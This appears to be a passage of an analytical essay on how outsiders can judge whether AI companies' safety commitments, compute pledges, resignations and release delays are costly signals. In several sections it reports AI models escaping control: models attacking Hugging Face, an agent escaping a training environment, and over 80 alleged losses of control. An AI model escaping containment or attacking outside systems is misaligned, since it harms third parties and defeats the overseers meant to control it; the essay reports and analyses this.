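All 16 companies that signed the commitments reported what their models could do, which the market rewards anyway. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Apple's and OpenAI's scores for keeping the same commitments differed by 70 percentage points, so outsiders could learn very little from a signature alone. The wording was also vague, and nobody can say exactly when a company has failed to "advance privacy". OpenAI's separate 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling superhuman AI was more specific.

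### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more definite promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a safety framework, a company's published rules for what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. According to the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if Anthropic cannot keep up with the necessary safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026.

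Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies were inconclusive. Anthropic also said the federal government had done little about AI safety. One company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, since the research organization RAND thought stopping the most capable government hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

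GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to stop development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The argument about impossible safeguards therefore explains why Anthropic might have had to pause, but not why it could not have kept its promise, since it could always have stopped. The difficulty was that its competitors would have carried on, so a pause would have hurt Anthropic and might not have made the world much safer.

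The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress toward them. Some are easy to meet, such as launching "moonshot" projects in information security, which Anthropic could do by starting almost any ambitious project. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The reports are an installment cost, and anyone can see whether they appear on time. Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July.

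The damage to Anthropic was mainly to its reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Other companies' promises therefore became less believable too. Customers do not seem to have minded much, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly.

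The revision should lower an outsider's opinion of Anthropic somewhat. Suppose half of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would drop a burdensome promise once it became clear that rivals would not match it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and an outsider who had put the probability that Anthropic was careful at 50% would lower it to about 36%. In Anthropic's favor, it announced and explained the change. A company that cared only about its image might have left the promise in place and hoped that nobody would notice when it came due.

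### OpenAI's escape clause and missing ratings

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

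Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause does make the framework a weaker signal, because a rival's carelessness can release OpenAI from its promise and OpenAI decides when that has happened. Outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgment. However, a promise with stated limits may last longer than one without them. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years.

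In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's "critical" thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The 2025 version requires safeguards for such models during development as well as before release. OpenAI says the changes tighten the framework, and they may well do so. But both companies reopened their rules just as the strictest ones were about to apply. A promise about a distant capability commits a company to little if the company can rewrite it before the capability arrives.

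OpenAI has also faced accusations of breaking a framework that was still in force. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, found no such tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project had made a similar accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

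OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the new models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had demonstrated.

These are a watchdog's accusations, not a court's findings. If they are right, the breach is odd, because filling in four ratings would have taken OpenAI very little effort. It seems more likely that OpenAI interpreted its own framework differently, or that nobody senior paid attention, than that it calculated it would gain from a breach. A larger penalty might have led someone at the company to check whether it was complying.

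### When sanctions make commitments work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy successful strategies, to study when companies keep such promises. In its model, two teams race to build a powerful AI system and win a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out its winnings.

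If the prize is large, the cost of the precautions hardly matters, and the result depends on how many times as fast unsafe teams are (*s*) and their risk of disaster (*p*). Two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so both teams are better off being safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behavior spreads on its own only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is between them, everyone would be better off being safe, but unsafe behavior spreads.

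Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to act safely. A team can refuse to promise and take risks without any penalty. If it promises and then cheats, the other team can slow it down, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. In one version, the cheating team loses 1 unit of speed and the team that punishes it loses 0.3. A cheating team moving at 1.5 therefore drops to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. Teams that promised, kept their word and punished cheating came to dominate in part of the range where safe behavior had not spread by itself. When punishing slowed a team as much as being punished did, some cheating teams survived. An outside institution could do the punishing with similar results, though a smaller penalty worked less well.

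The successful teams in this model made conditional promises and were safe only if the other team had promised too. OpenAI's escape clause and Anthropic's revised policy are conditional in a similar way, so a company that refuses to bind itself alone is not necessarily careless. Leaving companies free to stay silent also had an advantage in the model. When the risk of disaster was low, punishing all risk-taking discouraged innovation that would have benefited everyone, while punishing only broken promises did not.

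Real AI companies have weaker sanctions against each other than the teams in the model do. In the model, a team can see that the other has cheated and slow it down directly. OpenAI can't slow Google down for breaking a promise, and usually can't tell whether Google has broken one. Customers, employees or a government would have to impose the penalty, and nobody was responsible for doing so under the White House commitments.

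### How law changes the price

California was the first American state to give someone that job. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

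SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models or how the company manages that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to a company that falsely claimed to have completed a test. It is much less likely to apply to an executive who says that safety is a priority, because such a vague statement is hard to prove false.

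The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, or $1 million every ten and a half minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, or an hour and 45 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Even if a company were certain to be caught, the current fine alone would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to it.

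SB 53 probably makes it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. The Midas Project could find OpenAI's missing ratings because the law requires companies to publish both their frameworks and a report on each new model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check them. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks.

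The drawback is that companies choose what to promise. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires little, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. A company that expects enforcement also has a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep legal compliance documents separate from their better-known voluntary policies, and they may be able to break a promise in the voluntary policy without breaking the law.

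California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also turned to older laws, suing OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

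Bonta is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he also wants restitution, any profits from the violations and court orders to stop the practices. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests its models could cost it far more than the fines. If he wins, safety assurances that looked like cheap talk will have cost OpenAI money. Florida has gone further in one respect by suing Sam Altman as well as the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers. An executive who might have to pay personally has more reason to be careful about what he says.

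The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act, and the code requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but the duties under the Act also apply to companies that don't sign.

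Selling shares to the public further increases how much a company can lose by making false safety claims. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus for a share offering without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors are also liable unless they show they took reasonable care. The special legal protection for companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. If a false safety claim came to light after Anthropic's planned $100 billion offering and the shares fell 5% below the offering price, investors could seek up to $5 billion.

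| Law | What can trigger a penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A false statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A misleading business practice | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution | 1.6 seconds, for one fine |
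| EU AI Act | A breach of the duties for general-purpose AI | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |
| US Securities Act | A false or misleading prospectus | Investors' losses, measured from the offering price | 37 days, for a $5 billion loss |

Outsiders can use a prospectus to test what executives say elsewhere. If a chief executive boasts of a safeguard in interviews and the prospectus leaves it out or hedges it, the company's lawyers may have been unwilling to stand behind the claim. Warnings in a prospectus are less revealing, because any company, careful or careless, has a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, including a catastrophe caused by its models.

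### Lobbying and political spending

Companies also try to influence the consequences of breaking their promises. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied over it. Legislators cut the maximum fine, added the exception for statements made in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A company that lobbies for changes like these is reducing the penalties it could face for breaking its own promises. But a careful company might also want them because it fears being punished for honest mistakes, so opposing a strict bill is only moderate evidence of carelessness. Supporting one is also ambiguous, because a company may do so to hurt its rivals.

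OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The attack on Hugging Face had not triggered any of the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI now wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

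The request is some evidence of care, since the new duty would bind OpenAI and expose it to fines. But OpenAI made the request a month after an embarrassing failure, when it had already announced stronger monitoring of its own. It also defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Anthropic also gave up little by supporting SB 53 before it passed, since it already had a safety framework.

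Political donations are harder to dismiss as cheap talk than public statements are. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who oppose strict state rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual.

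Political donations are sunk costs, but these were small compared with the sums at stake. Anthropic's $20 million was roughly a day's revenue at its end-of-2025 rate, and a company could easily spend that much to improve its image or to get rules that suited it. Outsiders can learn more from whether a company supports rules it does not already meet, or penalties large enough to hurt it. For instance, campaigning to raise SB 53's maximum fine to a share of revenue would be much riskier for a company that expected to break its promises than for one that expected to keep them.

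## Staff, money and computing power devoted to safety

Money is no longer the scarcest resource at the leading AI companies. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but it will need more computing power than the roughly $800 billion worth it has already committed to buy. A chip running safety experiments can't train a more capable model or answer a customer's question at the same time. Outsiders should therefore learn more from a company's decision to set chips aside for safety than from a speech or a donation. The same is true of a decision to assign skilled researchers to safety.

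How much a company gives up by devoting chips to safety research depends on how it would otherwise have used them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers reduces the service they get now but doesn't delay the next model. Taking them from capability research delays everything the lab hopes to offer later, but also gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives.

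In one of Gan's cases, going at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. So a company that keeps its capability research at full size may still be careful if it is turning customers away to make room for safety research.

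Outsiders learn less from the shares of staff, money and computing power that companies report devoting to safety. Safety work has no agreed definition, so each company can choose its own, and no outside auditor checks the figures. Much of the work also pays for itself. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product, so even a company that cared little about safety would have wanted to do it.

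### How the definition changes the number

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year, and someone adds up its safety spending under increasingly broad definitions. The amounts here are invented.

| Work added to the total | Spending | Safety share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling powerful models, and tests for dangerous abilities | $30 million | 3% |
| Monitoring of the company's own AI agents | $40 million | 7% |
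| Content moderation | $50 million | 12% |
| Security | $80 million | 20% |
| Product reliability | $100 million | 30% |

The company could truthfully report anything from 3% to 30%, depending on what it counts as safety. A careless competitor of the same size might spend only $5 million on work that meets the narrowest definition and the same as the careful company on everything else. Under that definition, the careful company would report 3% and the competitor 0.5%, but under the broadest they would report 30% and 27.5%, and an outsider could hardly tell them apart. The broadest definition includes moderation, security and reliability, which most companies need to satisfy regulators, protect an expensive model and keep customers, whether or not they worry about catastrophes.

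The narrowest definition of safety work isn't always the right one, because it can leave out security that keeps thieves from getting a dangerous model. Outsiders would learn most if companies published figures for each category separately, so that readers could choose which ones to count.

Companies can also choose which budget to measure safety spending against. The $30 million in the first row is 3% of the whole budget but would be 6% of a $500 million research budget. Counting staff instead of dollars doesn't avoid these problems, because an engineer who teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully is making it both safer and easier to sell.

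### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a new team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years (Fortune, 2024). The team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem OpenAI called superalignment.

OpenAI did not say how quickly the team would get its promised share. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that the pledge could have meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year.

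The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has since grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its computing power grew at the same rate, it was 27 times larger by mid-2026, and OpenAI could have kept its promise in full with about 0.7% of the total.

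By most accounts, the team got far less than OpenAI had promised. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received the promised 20%. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and OODA Loop cites a team member who said the leaders often refused even a fraction of the promised amount. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary of its investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

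Several of these sources were anonymous, and some may be the same people talking to different reporters. But Leike wrote under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. Sutskever resigned too, and OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months after announcing it.

OpenAI and Altman later said the company was still keeping the pledge, which they described as covering safety work across the whole company. Few people had understood it that way, because the original announcement had presented the new team and the computing power as parts of one effort. The broader reading made the pledge much easier to keep. In the example above, a company that devotes 3% to controlling and testing powerful models reaches 20% once it counts monitoring, moderation and security.

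Nobody outside OpenAI could measure the resources the team was getting, so the company ran little risk of punishment for falling short. The public learned about the shortfall only because employees talked about it.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave another figure of about 20%, this time for the extra computing power that its new safety monitoring requires (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A job that used 100 chip-hours would now take 120, so monitoring would make up a sixth of the total. This is an installment cost, but OpenAI announced the monitoring after its models had attacked Hugging Face, when even a careless company would have wanted to prevent another attack.

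OpenAI has also made binding concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve its restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This duty doesn't set a minimum for what the company spends on safety.

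Gan's model only partly supports the argument that a company can't sensibly promise a fixed share before it knows which safety methods will work. Among the constant shares Gan tested, committing early had little downside unless safety work also advanced capabilities.

### The newest figures

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called for slower development, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

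The 6% figure leaves out the chips that serve customers. You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, which is only a guess, safety work used about $300 million worth of computing that quarter, or 3% of the total.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share of computing power spent on safety does not measure the company's whole effort. This is fair, since a researcher can spend months thinking about a problem that takes an afternoon to test. But a company with a low share can always say that its safety work needs little computing power.

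The 6% figure is somewhat more believable because it is modest. A company that only wanted to impress people could have chosen a broader definition and reported a higher share, especially when OpenAI had once promised 20%. But the figure covers a single week, and Anthropic chose the week and the categories. If Anthropic published the same measurement every quarter, outsiders could see whether the share fell when competition increased.

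Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). The total is easier to verify than how it is used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how outsiders estimate the computing power that five American developers use for research and development and for running their models. But finding out how much of the research was about safety requires access to a company's internal records. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with continuing, employee-like access, monitor measurements such as the 6%.

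Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make such records comparable. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, user, model and data. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat this basic version too easily. With extra auditing, they think the error could be limited to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

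The scheme is designed to verify a slowdown. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, so an error of 6% would hardly matter. But for a safety share like Anthropic's, the error could be as large as the share itself. A dishonest company could double its reported safety share by relabeling a few capabilities experiments as safety research, and auditors might not notice.

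Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not seem to have published a comparable share. Neither American nor Chinese companies appear to publish regular counts of their safety staff. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists recent safety measures at five Chinese companies, including outside tests and new guardrails, but readers can't tell from these measures how many people or chips the work took. The lack of figures is poor evidence that Chinese companies spend less on safety, because most American companies don't publish any either.

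Accounting rules in the United States and Hong Kong require companies to report their total research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. A share prospectus can therefore omit safety spending, although a figure there would be more credible because investors can sue over false statements. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies listed in Hong Kong, can combine safety research with other research and development. So can Anthropic, which filed publicly for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially.

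Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people it affects. This status legally allows directors to spend on safety at shareholders' expense, but does not require them to spend any particular amount. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

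A month later, Amodei (2026) gave a different impression in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Each account suits its audience, since investors like to hear that such sacrifices are small, while recruits and the public like to hear that they are large. If Anthropic published an itemized safety budget, both audiences would see the same figures.

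### What employees risk by speaking

Employees often know how their company uses its AI chips, and they can lose money, friends and future jobs by criticizing their employer. Their statements may therefore be costly signals even when the same statements from their chief executive are cheap talk.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI had become too dangerous. He left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Most researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon's loss is a sunk cost, which makes his warning that AI could kill everyone hard to dismiss as an advertisement for Anthropic.

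Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about how careful Anthropic is. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would force it to. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. That gives him some reason to criticize a competitor, but a warning about the whole industry could also lower the value of those shares.

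People who resign in protest are also unrepresentative of a company's staff. The most worried employees are the most likely to leave, and reporters seldom interview satisfied ones. A company known for caution may even have more of these resignations than a careless one, because it hires more people who worry about AI.

A single resignation is weak evidence that a large company is careless about safety. Suppose 1,000 employees might resign publicly over safety, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so in a given year if the company is careful and a 1 in 100 chance if it is careless. At least one will resign in 86% of years at the careful company and in practically every year at the careless one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Five or more will resign in about 5% of years at the careful company and 97% at the careless one, a ratio of about 18. In practice this second ratio would be lower,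 because colleagues talk to each other and often leave together.

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 were more like the second case. That August, Fortune (2024) named ten safety researchers who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. It cited a former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, who said the resignations had badly depleted the company's staff working on the dangers of highly capable AI. Leike complained that safety had come second to products, and other insiders described a specific promise that OpenAI had not kept. Some of the ten may have left because they had better offers. One of them, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a competitor.

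Outsiders can partly correct for selection by listening to people who stay. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. At least one senior researcher who stayed therefore shared the worry. A company that tolerates such remarks probably cares less about protecting its image than one that would fire him for them.

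People who sign open letters usually give up much less. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It doesn't accuse any employer, and its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so a junior researcher at either company ran little risk by signing. The letter is good evidence that concern about AI is common inside the companies, but it reveals little about which of them is most careful.

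Job applicants also send signals. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention the practice mainly to show Anthropic that they fit in, which would mislead competitors about how much it matters. A candidate who turned down a better-paid offer would be more convincing, but companies rarely publish the offers their recruits rejected.

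Anonymous sources risk less than employees who speak publicly, though an employer may still find out who they are. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released, and that some questioned whether to train new ones. Readers can't tell how these sources were chosen or what they might gain. But the account would be badly wrong only if several of them had misled reporters in the same way, and their claim is about specific models that their employers could let outsiders test.

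## Delayed releases and pledges to slow down

A company that agrees with its employees' worries about a model can delay the release. A delay is harder to fake than a speech because the company gives up the benefits of releasing the model sooner. But AI companies also delay releases when a government stops them, when they are short of chips, or when a model doesn't work well enough to sell. Careless companies have these problems as often as careful ones, so a delay is good evidence of care only if the company chose to wait and had no other strong reason to.

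How much a company gives up depends on what it delays. If a finished model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, releasing it six weeks late costs about $2.3 billion in sales, plus the revenue from any customers who sign up with a competitor in the meantime and stay there. However, the company's researchers can keep using the model, and chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead. A company that cared only about building the most powerful AI might lose little from this kind of delay.

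A company that delays training its next model loses no revenue at first, because its current products stay on sale, but it gives up part of its lead over competitors. Limiting how employees use a new model slows research, and the slowdown grows as AI does a larger share of the research.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It published smaller versions in stages and the largest one nine months later. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little money by waiting, and the warning brought it a lot of publicity.

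Anthropic probably gave up more in 2022. It had a working version of its chatbot Claude months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but used it for safety research and didn't release Claude until March 2023. ChatGPT was famous by then, though nobody can say how many customers Claude would have won with an earlier release. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* treated Anthropic's restraint as a costly signal. But few outsiders knew about the model at the time, so the delay could reassure most people only in hindsight.

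### Mythos Preview and the supply of chips

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. It gave access to selected companies and organizations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Skeptics suggested that Anthropic limited the release because it didn't have enough chips to serve such a large model to the public.

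Safety concerns and a shortage of chips may both explain the restriction, and the shortage weakens the signal even if the concerns are sincere. Suppose 90% of careful labs would restrict a model like this, however many chips they had. Suppose also that 10% of careless labs would restrict it if they had plenty of chips, and 60% would if they were short. If outsiders know the lab had plenty of chips, a careful lab is 9 times as likely as a careless one to restrict the model. If they know it was short, a careful lab is only 1.5 times as likely to do so. If they think plenty and shortage are equally likely, the ratio is about 2.6.

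The way Anthropic restricted the model favors the safety explanation somewhat. It chose participants who maintained important software and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. A company limited only by a lack of chips would more likely have sold access to whoever paid most.

A shortage of chips can also fully explain a delay. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. DeepSeek wanted to finish the model and couldn't, so the delay isn't evidence of how much the company would give up for safety. If DeepSeek had said the delay was for safety, outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

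### Delays that the government imposed

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, as Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal, and the models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to organizations that the government had vetted. The administration had pressured OpenAI to do so, and OpenAI objected to the process becoming permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

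Neither delay is evidence that the company cared about safety, because a careless company would also have had to obey. The withdrawal may not even be evidence that Anthropic's models were dangerous. A commentator quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the administration was mainly pursuing a feud with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits on military uses of Claude.

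The episode helps outsiders estimate what a voluntary delay would cost. Anthropic went 19 days without its two best models, yet its revenue kept growing quickly. The interruption apparently did no lasting commercial damage, so a company that voluntarily delays a release by two or three weeks may not be risking much.

Government pressure also makes later voluntary delays harder to interpret. According to the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary" framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. If officials privately ask a company to wait, the company can present the delay as its own decision. Even without such a request, a company that expects officials to block its model loses little by waiting.

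### OpenAI's pauses after its models escaped

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the new safeguards came at "great cost". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it was also slowing down because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability.

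The first two weeks of the pause are weak evidence of care, since almost any company would stop training after such an attack, if only to limit its legal liability. Keeping the largest runs on hold after smaller ones had resumed is better evidence, though OpenAI launched Astra within a month of announcing the pause.

OpenAI also adopted a rule that could cause further delays: it must pause an activity if it can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes, TechSpot reports. The rule imposes an installment cost because each false alarm that takes longer to resolve leaves expensive chips idle. A careful company would accept more false alarms than a careless one, but to judge OpenAI by this, outsiders would need to know how often it actually pauses.

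In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says this pause had "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI was unusually short of chips that month. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was so popular. Any chips the pause freed could have served paying customers, which would have offset part of the cost.

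### Amodei's September plan

Amodei wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* after the Hugging Face attack, but his main concern was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached a critical level of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps.

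The plan's first step was for every leading AI company to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to make the others do the same. The evaluators would also make the rest of the plan easier to check, because they could see whether a company that promised to slow down had done so.

In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Anthropic could not take this step alone. Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

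The third step was for the United States and other democracies to seek a similar agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic can only argue for such an agreement, since governments would have to make it.

The plan therefore did not commit Anthropic to slow down on its own. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. If he is right, that is a good reason to adopt the plan, but it makes support for the second and third steps a weak signal, because a company that expects to lose nothing from a slowdown can support one without caring about safety.

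### What Anthropic did alone in November

Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower development at the frontier. He also announced several steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for the law.

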